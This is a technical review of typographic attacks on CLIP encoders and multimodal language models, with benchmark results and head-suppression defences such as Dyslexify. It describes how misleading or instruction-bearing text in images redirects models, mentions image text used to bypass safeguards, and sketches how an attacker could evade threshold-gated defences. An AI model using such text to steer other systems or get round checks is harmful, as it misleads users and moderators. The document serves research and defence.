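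Still, the results weaken one argument for the importance of captions. Stevens and colleagues concluded from DINOv2 that a model could not learn features like CLIP's for accidents and Brazil from images alone. But DINOv2 groups written words no better than an untrained network, so it may be a poor guide to what training on images alone can achieve. Repeating their search in DINOv3-H would test that conclusion more rigorously.

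## How do typographic attacks work, and how well do they work now?

An encoder that links written words to the things they name can respond to a label as if it were the thing itself. A typographic attack exploits this by placing misleading text in a picture, so that the model identifies what the text names instead of what the picture shows. When OpenAI announced CLIP's multimodal neurons in 2021, it warned of such attacks and said that a handwritten note is often enough.

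Many CLIP-type encoders still have this weakness. Multimodal language models, which connect a vision encoder to a language model, vary much more. The best of them almost always ignore a stray word on a note, but text that suggests an answer to the user's question still often misleads them.

### How a note changes the answer

In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares the image's embedding with the embedding of each label. If there are two labels, A and B, with cosine similarities $s_A$ and $s_B$ to the image, the probability of A is:

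$$p_A=\frac{e^{100\,s_A}}{e^{100\,s_A}+e^{100\,s_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The factor of 100 is the largest value that CLIP's developers allowed for the logit scale, 1/τ. The numbers below are an invented example of what might happen when someone sticks a note with the word "iPod" on an apple.

| Picture | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | 100 × difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
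| Apple | 0.28 | 0.22 | 6 | 99.8% apple |
| Apple with note | 0.25 | 0.27 | −2 | 88% iPod |

Neither similarity changed by more than 0.05, but the answer reversed. The odds depend only on the difference between the two similarities, and each 0.01 of difference multiplies them by about 2.7. The plain apple's classification, at 99.8%, therefore looks safer than it is, because the gap is only 0.06.

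The note raises the similarity to "iPod" because CLIP has learned to match writing with captions that repeat it. Similarity measurements by Lin and colleagues suggest that a written word can match a label about as well as a photograph does.

The similarity to "apple" falls even though the apple is still fully visible, because CLIP scales every embedding to length one. When the writing adds a new component, the components for the fruit shrink. The final comparison adds up whatever agrees with the label and has no step for deciding whether the evidence came from the object or from a piece of paper attached to it.

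### The experiments of 2021

Goh and colleagues put false handwritten labels on common objects, including an apple, and found that the labels often changed CLIP's classification. To measure how often this works, they then wrote a program that printed a short text eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A linear classifier trained on the output of the RN50-x4 model labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly before the attack. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's first choice to the target category.

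| Text added | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attacks in the study succeeded 97% of the time. In one example, the word "pizza" on a photograph of a chihuahua lowered the probability of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised that of "pizza" to 83.7%. The team used unusually effective texts rather than random words. They found some by looking for neurons sensitive to text, and others by searching ImageNet's category names for short ones that worked.

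The attacks with "$$$" and "meow" are the most informative about CLIP's units, because neither text resembles the name of its target, so matching by spelling can't explain why they work. OpenAI attributes the "$$$" attack to CLIP's finance neuron (number 1330), which responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The text activates this neuron, and its activity counts toward the label "piggy bank" even when the picture shows a dog.

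The explanation would be stronger if the team had shown that switching the neuron off stops the attack. Other neurons may also respond to "$$$" and contribute to the error. Still, the linear classifier uses no text encoder, so the confusion must already exist in the vision encoder's output. Zero-shot classification may be even easier to mislead, since Dreyer and colleagues found that classifiers trained on image embeddings were much more robust to writing in images than classification with CLIP's text labels.

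### CLIP and the Stroop effect

People also find it hard to ignore writing. In the Stroop test, they have to name the ink colour of a printed colour word. They answer more slowly and make more mistakes when the two don't match, such as when "green" is printed in red. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same task and found a very high error rate. They noted that CLIP, unlike a person, can't take more time over a harder item.

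*Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with computer-generated images of 11 colour words in various fonts, sizes and positions. The word never matched the colour of its letters. On a white background, CLIP labelled 81.1% of the images with the written colour and 16.7% with the colour of the letters. On coloured backgrounds, it labelled 59.5% with the written colour, 38.0% with the background colour and 2.4% with the colour of the letters.

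Changing the question hardly affected how often CLIP gave the background colour. It did so for 38.0% of images when the labels referred to the colour of the font, and for 38.6% when they referred to the colour of the background. CLIP differs from people in this respect, because a person in a Stroop test knows the task and tries to suppress the word, whereas CLIP's vision encoder computes the same embedding whatever the question is.

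These failures have causes besides reading. Arias and colleagues found that CLIP rarely predicts "white", "grey" or "black" when another colour is present, even in images of plain shapes without text. Letters also cover little of an image, so their colour is a weaker signal than a coloured background.

The researchers also looked for neurons that respond to a colour whether it appears in the letters, in the background or as a written name. They found some in shallower layers than the multimodal neurons Goh and colleagues had described. Neurons for particular colour words were more common in deeper layers.

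### Handwritten notes in real photographs

The largest test with real photographs is *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,162 images. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with a handwritten English word unrelated to the object. They used 206 different words. For comparison, the team made two more versions of every photograph, one with the writing painted over in the colour of the note and one with the word added back in a computer font.

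For each photograph, an encoder chose between two labels, the object and the written word. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score below that means the encoder chose the written word more often. Across 99 encoders, accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower with handwriting than on the clean photographs, and about 36 points lower with the computer font. Tests that add text digitally, such as the one from 2021, may therefore somewhat overstate the effect of handwriting.

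The table shows how much the encoders differ. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are transformers of similar size, with patches 16 and 32 pixels wide.

| Encoder | Training data | Clean photographs | With handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet RN50-x4 | OpenAI | 98.2% | 32.9% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 97.6% | 39.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 98.6% | 58.7% |
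| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, 1 billion examples | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | CommonPool, 128 million examples | 88.1% | 89.8% |

OpenAI's original models are the most vulnerable to these attacks, whatever their size. RN50-x4, in which Goh and colleagues studied most of their neurons, labeled about two-thirds of the photographs with the written word. Among encoders trained on LAION-2B, those with smaller image patches were generally more vulnerable, and larger notes lowered accuracy more. The number of parameters made no clear difference.

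The notes did not mislead the encoder in the last row at all, probably because it had not learned to read. It saw only 128 million training examples, fewer than the roughly 200 million that Park and colleagues' models needed before they could read captions. It was also worse at recognising objects, so stopping training early is not a practical defence. ViT-B/16 also did worse on SCAM after more training, scoring 80.1% after a billion examples from DataComp, another web collection, but 68.4% after 13 billion from a larger version of it.

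The choice of data matters even when the amount of training is the same. After a billion examples from the unfiltered CommonPool collection, ViT-B/16 scored 88.7%. It scored 71.2% when the developers kept only the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as most similar. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passes CLIP's weakness on to the new model. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that such filters favour images whose captions repeat the writing in them. Filtering may also make training more efficient, in which case the encoder would start to read sooner.

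The attack is easier when the encoder chooses between only two labels, since the written word is the only alternative to the right answer. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, used 100 ImageNet categories instead. An image-editing model added the name of a wrong category to each photograph, placing it to suit the scene. Five encoders trained on LAION-2B still chose the written category for 31% to 37% of the images and the right one for 55% to 62%. The largest encoder did best by only a few percentage points.

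### How much of the weakness reaches a language model?

Westerhoff and colleagues also showed the same photographs to LLaVA and other multimodal language models and asked them to pick the object or the written word.

| System | Clean photographs | With handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
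| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All the LLaVA models use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder for 336-pixel images, which scored 33.9% by itself. The largest LLaVA scored 84.9% with that encoder, so the encoder's output must contain enough information about the object for a capable language model to answer correctly. Model size doesn't fully explain the scores, since Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than a LLaVA model with far fewer parameters.

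A better encoder didn't help in the one case that Westerhoff and colleagues tested. They trained a version of LLaVA with an encoder that had scored 74.8% on SCAM by itself. The new system scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original, and it also did worse on clean photographs. The experiment used one small language model and no tuning, so it doesn't rule out a benefit. The new system did worse possibly because such systems usually receive the encoder's patches and not its final embedding. An encoder whose final embedding gives little weight to writing may still pass the letters on through the patches.

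Adding the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made almost no difference either.

### Results for newer models

Newer systems cope well with SCAM's notes but not with text tailored to the picture and the question. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four models on SCAM and two harder collections. In the first, SceneTAP, a planning system chooses misleading text and a place for it that suits the scene. In the second, a multimodal model writes the misleading text. The table shows how often each model still answered correctly.

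| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | Text written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

Hard questions can't explain most of the low scores in the last column. In a sample with equal numbers of questions from the three collections, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 88.9% on the clean images. Their average on any one collection must therefore have been at least about 67%, which is what it would be if they had answered every question from the other two correctly.

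Lu and colleagues used the same sample to test what makes the text effective. With the misleading text, the two models averaged 57.1%. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, lowering its contrast or changing its font raised this only to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. The changes in appearance were mild and probably left the text legible, so the result shows that appearance matters little as long as the model can read the text.

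The text also has to be relevant to the question for the attack to work. Replacing it with words unrelated to the user's question brought accuracy almost back to its level on clean images, whether or not the new words fitted the picture. A CLIP encoder can't distinguish relevant from irrelevant text in this way, because it never receives the question.

Liu, Ye and colleagues tested other recent models on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 70.1% correctly, InternVL3.5-8B 58.2% and Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters 48.2%. The larger versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter versions. There are no scores for the same questions on clean images, so we can't tell how much of the error is due to the text.

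The most recent models in these tests are two versions of Google's Gemini. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added a misleading statement to videos as on-screen text and, in a separate test, to the typed question. They counted how often the model gave the wrong answer that the statement suggested. The questions in MMA-Bench are about which object appears in a video, while those in WorldSense are multiple-choice and require more reasoning.

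| Model | MMA-Bench, on-screen | MMA-Bench, typed | WorldSense, on-screen | WorldSense, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.3% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.6% | 0.8% | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.5% | 0.8% | 41.0% | 46.6% |

Without any misleading statement, the two Gemini models chose the same wrong answers on WorldSense about 10% of the time, so the attack added about 31 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same models almost never mistook one object for another on MMA-Bench.

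The wording may explain part of this difference. In the spoken version of the attack, the MMA-Bench statement named an object, while the WorldSense statement presented one of the options as the answer. WorldSense's questions are also harder, and a model may rely more on a hint when its own prediction is uncertain.

### A confused encoder or a misled language model?

These results point to two different failures. In CLIP, the writing changes the image's embedding so that it lies closer to the wrong label than to the correct one. The writing doesn't need to contain an instruction. In a multimodal language model, the encoder may represent both the object and the writing correctly, and the error arises when the language model treats the writing as a reliable answer or a command.

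For the Gemini models, the second failure seems more likely, because the misleading statement worked about as well on WorldSense when it was typed into the question, where the vision encoder doesn't read it. An experiment by Liu, Ye and colleagues supports this for other models. Reducing the influence of attention heads that carry written text raised the accuracy of their CLIP encoders by 17 to 23 percentage points on the ImageNet photographs with added text. A similar change inside the encoders of seven multimodal language models raised their average accuracy on RIO-Bench by less than two points. However, the two changes were not identical, and the method may have missed some of the relevant heads in the newer encoders.

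The distinction is clearest when the text is an instruction. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work in which text in an image gave the model a different task from the one the user had set. People have also used text in images to bypass language models' safeguards. A model has to read such text well to follow it, so better reading can increase the risk. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger LLaVA models were better at both reading and resisting misleading words. However, they cite a study of written instructions by Kimura and colleagues in which models that read better were less resistant.

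The two failures need different remedies. For an encoder that only has to recognise objects, developers can try to remove the influence of writing. A language model that has to read signs, forms or charts for its users needs to keep the text but treat it as part of the scene, not as a message from the user. Its developers can also limit what it may do in response to text in an image.

### Search, moderation and medicine

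An image search built on CLIP ranks pictures by their similarity to the query, so misleading text in a picture can move it up the list. In the invented example, the labelled apple had a similarity of 0.27 to "iPod", which might place it among pictures of real iPods.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers also use CLIP models for content moderation and in medicine. In one of its examples, an ordinary CLIP model saw a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it and gave "banana" a probability of 96.8% and "firearm" 3.2%. With two labels and a logit scale of 100, this corresponds to a difference in similarity of only about 0.034. A single picture doesn't show how often a moderation system would fail, and such systems may combine CLIP with other checks. The paper also concludes that typographic attacks are a real risk for a model that diagnoses skin lesions.

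Chen and Ghadiyaram tested multimodal language models on content moderation. When they added speech that described a harmful video as safe, the models detected about 18% less of the harmful content. On-screen text may have a larger or smaller effect.

Moderation can also fail because people and models read different things in the same image. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 images that each contain two texts, one in thin outlines and one in soft shading. Ten people read the shaded text correctly in 96.3% of the full-size images. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read it correctly at most 1% of the time, even when told how to look for it, though they usually read the outlined text. Shrinking the images to 64 pixels across removed the outlines, and the models then read the shaded text 94% to 100% of the time.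 The study tested reading, not classification, but it suggests that a model and a human moderator could base their decisions on different messages.

### Vehicles, robots and agents that read screens

The results above are only indirect evidence about driving. SCAM contains traffic signs, and some of its notes carry phrases such as "no left turn", but the models only had to name objects. A wrong answer about a photograph does not show that a car would brake or turn wrongly, because a car's cameras capture a sign from changing distances and angles, and the car may also use maps, other sensors or separate sign-recognition software. Westerhoff and colleagues cite earlier work that applied typographic attacks to driving systems based on multimodal language models, as do Liu, Ye and colleagues.

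Chen and Ghadiyaram came closer to measuring an effect on actions. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to choose between robot tasks, based on an existing set of simulated household tasks, and added misleading speech and text. The model chose the wrong task in 70% of cases, but no robot carried out the choice. This model was also much easier to mislead than Gemini in the other tests, so the figure may not apply to stronger systems.

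Typographic attacks are a harder problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because most of what they see is text and they need to read it to do their work. Some of that text comes from strangers, for example in emails, advertisements and web comments. The tests described here used single images or videos with a fixed question, and did not measure how often an agent would act on such text. The WorldSense results are the closest comparison, because the misleading text in that test also bears directly on the task. They suggest that an agent's ability to tell a "taxi" note from a clock doesn't reliably predict how it will treat a sentence that tells it what to choose.

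## Can reading be switched off without harming sight?

An encoder that only sorts photographs of objects gains little from reading, and misleading text, such as a note stuck to an apple, can make it fail. Several teams have therefore tried to stop CLIP-type encoders from reading. The most informative attempts switch off a few attention heads, because they also show where in the encoder the reading happens. They prevent many of the errors that misleading text causes, and usually lower accuracy on ordinary photographs by about a percentage point or less. But they also make the encoder much worse at reading text that a user needs.

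### Averaged weights and a learned prefix

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, trained CLIP further on photographs with wrong category names printed on them, then took a weighted average of the old and new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{patched}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{retrained}}$$

PAINT sets α by testing on images with and without misleading text. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, it raised accuracy by 41 percentage points on 110 real photographs of objects with notes, and lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point.

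In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and learned a vector for one artificial word, which goes before the category name in each label, as in "a photo of a [prefix] dog". They trained this prefix to make CLIP classify images with misleading text correctly while changing its answers on clean images as little as possible. In a ViT-B/32, accuracy on real photographs with notes rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, while average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 60.9%. PAINT reached 55.0% on the same photographs with this smaller encoder. The spelling projection by Materzyńska and colleagues reached 63.6%, but it cut accuracy on the ordinary datasets to 49.5%.

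The prefix changes only the labels, so the embedding of a photograph with a note on it must still contain much information about the object. But neither method shows which parts of the encoder read text.

### How Dyslexify finds the heads that read

Hufe and colleagues first looked for the layers in which the class token picks up the written word. At every layer, they trained one linear classifier to name the photographed object and another to name the word printed over it. Accuracy on objects rose gradually through the network. Accuracy on words was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half and passed 99% at the end. Attention layers produced the improvement, while feed-forward layers tended to lower both scores, so the team searched for the cause among the attention heads. Their method, Dyslexify, has three steps.

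**Score every head.** The team printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured how much of the attention that the class token pays to the patches goes to the patches with text. If $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the weight that head i in layer ℓ gives to patch t of image x, the typographic attention score is:

$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

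Most heads showed no preference for the text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean.

The program chooses which heads to switch off by testing them one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. After switching off each head, it measures accuracy on ImageNet photographs with and without misleading text. The head stays off if accuracy on the images with text improves. The search ends when accuracy on the images without text has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

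**Cut the connection to the patches.** Dyslexify stops the chosen heads from adding anything to the class token and leaves the patches alone. In a graded version, the class token gives a share α of its attention to itself and divides the rest among the patches:

$$A'=\Big[\alpha,\ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_{\text{patches}}}{\sum_t A_t}\Big]$$

At α = 1, the head copies nothing from the patches. For the firearm with "banana" written on it, suppressing the heads raised the probability of "firearm" from 3.2% to 75.4%.

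Hufe and colleagues tested Dyslexify on five OpenCLIP encoders. It switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the attention heads, which was only eight of 144 in the smallest encoder. Accuracy rose by 9 to 31 percentage points on three sets of photographs with notes. On clean ImageNet photographs it changed by less than 0.7 points, though ViT-L/14's accuracy fell by 1.7 points on a test of aircraft models.

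Dyslexify also worked on a CLIP model for skin lesions. On one set of images, misleading text lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

### A sparse dictionary for each head

A head can attend to lettering without passing on what the letters spell. For example, it might copy the colour of the sign. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both where each head attends and what it outputs.

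They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on each of the last fifth of the encoder's layers. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can blend several heads into one feature. Here every head has its own dictionary, and a shared decoder combines the features to predict what the whole attention layer produces:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big([W_1x_1,\ldots,W_hx_h]+b\big),\qquad \hat o=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

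Here $x_i$ is the output of head i, and TopK keeps the 128 most active features. Training uses ImageNet photographs without their labels.

Two scores then identify lexical heads, the heads that mainly carry information about written text. The Clarity Score of a feature c is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the N images that activate it most:

$$CS(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(I_i,I_j\big)$$

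A feature for Siamese cats scores high because the images that activate it look alike. One feature in the study scored low because it responded to lettering such as "Tamron" and "Tabor" on otherwise unrelated pictures. A head counts as lexical if its features' average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer.

The Clarity score relies on CLIP grouping pictures by what they show. When the team printed words from a list of only five on the images used for scoring, CLIP grouped images that shared a word. In ViT-B/16, the correlation between the Clarity ranking and the heads' measured effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17. When the team compared the same images with DINOv2 instead, the correlation was 0.59, presumably because DINOv2 barely groups pictures by their words.

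The Text Attribution Score asks which patches activate a feature. The program adds text in a known position. For each patch t, it calculates how the feature's activation b would change if the class token attended to that patch slightly more:

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_t}=a_t\,(g_t-b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the attention weight, $s_t$ is its value before normalisation, and $g_t$ measures how well the patch's content matches the feature. The result is positive if the patch supports the feature more than the attention-weighted average does. The program averages the positive values separately over the patches with text and the patches without, then divides the text average by the sum of both averages. For example, averages of 0.03 with text and 0.01 without would give a score of 0.75.

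The two scores largely agree in the late layers. Liu and colleagues then redirect the class token's attention in the selected heads, as Dyslexify does, with α = 1.

### Random directions instead of a dictionary

The same team had published a method in July 2026 that needed less compute. Liu and colleagues replaced the learned features with random directions, 16 for each dimension of a head's output, and calculated text attribution for each one. The search used 1,280 images with added text and took 8 to 46 seconds per encoder.

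The July paper assumes that concepts lie along directions and argues that some random directions will come close to the one for text. If a single draw succeeds with probability p, the number of draws K needed to succeed at least once with probability P is:

$$K\geq\frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With p = 1%, 459 draws give a 99% chance of at least one success. Working inside one attention head helps because its output has few dimensions and mixes fewer concepts than a whole layer does.

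But the method scores a head by averaging over all its random directions, while the argument promises only one good direction. For random directions of this kind, the average positive attribution of a patch is proportional to

$$a_t\,\|v_t-o\|$$

where $v_t$ is what the patch offers the head and o is the head's output. The score therefore seems to measure mainly how much the head attends to text and how much the text patches stand out. It can work without any of the directions matching a concept.

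The three methods need different data. Dyslexify needs labelled images because it checks accuracy after each head. The July method needs no object labels, but it needs images in which the position of the text is known. The Clarity Score works with ordinary unlabelled photographs but requires training a dictionary.

### How the defences compare

The table gives average accuracy over five OpenCLIP encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. Azuma and Matsui built RTA-100, which has 1,000 images in 100 categories. The Disentangling set, from Materzyńska and colleagues, covers 19 categories, and the PAINT set is the 110 photographs described above. For the fourth set, an image-editing model added text to ImageNet photographs.

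| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT set | ImageNet with text | Clean ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, rerun in November | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% | 81.3% |
| Dyslexify, as published | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – | 81.0% |
| Random directions (July) | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
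| Clarity Score (November) | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Text Attribution Score (November) | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% | 81.1% |

The largest improvement is on the Disentangling set, where the Clarity Score raised accuracy from 45.6% to 82.4% while lowering it by one point on clean images. The comparison with the older methods on this set is only approximate because, judging by the percentages, their scores come from 180 images and the November scores from 160. Unprotected encoders did worse in November than in July (45.6% against 51.3%), so the smaller set was probably not easier.

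The July method has the highest average on the other three sets, so the trained dictionaries did not clearly improve the defence. Similarly, in a further test in the November paper, ranking the heads of ViT-B/16 by text attribution without a dictionary matched their measured effects slightly better than ranking them with one (a correlation of 0.65 against 0.57). The separate dictionaries do matter for the Clarity Score, whose correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.49 when all the heads shared one.

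### Is reading really concentrated in these heads?

Switching off any late heads might weaken the influence of text, so Liu and colleagues compared the heads chosen by the Clarity Score with 20 random sets of late heads in each encoder, all the same size as the chosen set. On ImageNet photographs with text, the average effect of switching off a random set ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the encoder. Switching off the chosen heads gained 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points in the largest encoder. Random sets also did much more harm on clean images, with average losses of 3.9 to 11.6 points.

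These results are good evidence that much of the written word's influence on the final embedding passes through a few late heads, but they don't show that all of it does. On ImageNet photographs with printed words, Dyslexify raised the average accuracy of its five encoders from 52.3% to 72.4%, compared with 81.2% for the same photographs without the words. Letters that hide part of the object may explain some of the shortfall, but not all of it, since blurring the text raised accuracy to 76.8%. After the July intervention, the encoders still labelled 13% to 23% of the images in RTA-100 with the written word.

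Some of the remaining influence may come from heads with intermediate scores. Liu and colleagues use thresholds to label only the heads with extreme scores as lexical or visual, and deliberately leave the rest unassigned.

The label "lexical" may also overstate what these heads do. Scrambled letter shapes produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The high-scoring heads therefore respond to the look of writing, whether or not it can be read. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border produced a fairly similar ranking, so some of its "lexical" heads may just attend to the edges of pictures. The experiments locate a route by which text reaches the class token, but they provide little evidence about where the encoder links a word to its meaning.

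The tests cover a narrow range of encoders and images. All five encoders are vision transformers trained on LAION-2B. The comparison omits OpenAI's original models, which were the most vulnerable on SCAM, and the ResNets in which Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons. The PAINT set has 110 photographs, too few to measure modest gains. The Clarity Score's 6.4-point gain on that set with ViT-L/14 has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +15.5.

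Lu and colleagues tested two of the defences on 8,558 attacks from SCAM and the two harder collections. Dyslexify corrected only 57.9% of the errors that the text caused in a ViT-B/16, and Defense-Prefix corrected only 39.3% in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. These figures aren't directly comparable because the encoders differ.

### What the encoder can no longer do

"Without harming sight" usually means without lowering accuracy on photographs of objects. For a user who needs to search documents or recognise shop signs, reading is part of sight, and the loss is large. Hufe and colleagues tested their encoders on matching cropped images of words to a short list of candidates. Dyslexify lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% in the smallest encoder and from 74.8% to 54.5% in the largest. The team advises against using the modified encoders for any task that benefits from reading. Liu and colleagues did not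 measure this loss for their own method.

The removal is also incomplete, because some encoders could still identify half of the words with these heads switched off. Switching them off removes much of an encoder's useful reading ability and still leaves it partly vulnerable.

A simpler defence leaves the encoder unchanged. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each image and blurred whatever it found. This beat Dyslexify on printed words in all five encoders and changed accuracy on clean photographs by less than 0.3 points. However, it has to run on every image, and it removes text the user may need. The team tested it only on text that a program had printed.

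Dyslexify protects only the class token, but multimodal language models usually receive the patches. For these models, Liu and colleagues therefore set the entire output of the selected heads to zero in their November experiments. With Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), this raised accuracy on the easier questions in RIO-Bench by about one point, but switching off random heads in the same layers worked just as well. Switching off the selected heads worked better than switching off random ones only on the hardest questions. With InternVL3.5, switching off the selected heads changed almost nothing.

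### Suppressing text only when it matters

Liu and colleagues also tried leaving the heads on until they become unusually active. For each selected head, they measured the size of its contribution to the class token, φ, on ordinary photographs without text. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation there, the encoder suppresses the head on a new image x only when:

$$\frac{\varphi(x)-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

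With heads chosen by the Clarity Score, this reduced the average loss on clean images from 1.0 points to 0.2, and the loss in the largest encoder from 3.3 points to 0.4. It also weakened the defence, with accuracy on the Disentangling set falling from 82.4% to 76.8%. The team chose θ using labelled images with misleading text, so this version cannot rely on unlabelled photographs alone.

The gate responds to text whether or not it is misleading, so a legitimate road sign may trigger it as easily as a false label. Similarly, Hufe and colleagues found that one of their attention heads also became active for watermarks and copyright notices in ordinary ImageNet photographs.

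A multimodal language model also receives the user's question, which can show whether the text in an image matters. Lu and colleagues used this in a defence called QuISE, which edits the image and leaves the encoder unchanged. The model first identifies any text that might affect its answer to the question. QuISE then makes two copies of the image and replaces that text with a different irrelevant word in each. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE accepts that answer. If the answers differ, QuISE keeps the model's answer for the original image, because the question probably depended on the text.

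Across four models, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by misleading text and made about 1% or less of the previously correct answers wrong. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80% of its normal score on questions that require reading. It kept only 40% when QuISE used one edited copy, so most of the protection for reading comes from comparing two copies. The remaining loss probably arises when both copies lead to the same wrong answer. QuISE also needs several extra model calls per question.

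Defense-Prefix doesn't change a plain CLIP encoder's image embedding, so a system could process an image once, then use labels with the prefix to identify objects and ordinary labels to identify words. Azuma and Matsui did not test this combination.

### Could an informed attacker get around it?

None of these teams tested its defence against someone who knew how it worked and tried to defeat it. Hufe and colleagues say such a test isn't feasible because text can't be optimised by following gradients. That reason is weak because an attacker can try thousands of words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, as Goh and colleagues did with category names in 2021.

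Changing the words or the font would probably not defeat Liu and colleagues' method, because the selected heads respond to the look of writing in general. The team thinks an attacker would have a better chance with strongly warped or very faint text, or with text that works through the unassigned heads. An attacker could also target the version with a gate by looking for writing that changes the answer while keeping each selected head just below its threshold. Because the set of heads is fixed, anyone with a copy of the protected encoder could run that search in private before putting up a sign.

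## Do units tied to groups of people make an encoder biased?

Several of CLIP's neurons link groups of people to stereotypes, and OpenAI listed three of them in 2021. Neuron 1895 responds to the Middle East and is associated with terrorism. Neuron 395 responds to immigration and to Latin America. Neuron 1257 fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compared this to earlier photo-tagging incidents in other models, which it considers unacceptable.

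These neurons show that CLIP learned harmful associations. Finding out whether they make its output biased requires separate tests of how the encoder treats pictures of people.

### Stereotypes in neurons and words

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a neuron that responds to the rendered words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that the link wasn't limited to one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared the image-based embeddings of words. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a cosine similarity of 0.52, and only words containing "terror" scored higher with "Terrorist".

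The two words look nothing alike, so spelling can't explain the match. But the comparison involves only pictures of words, so it doesn't show how CLIP treats a photograph of a Muslim.

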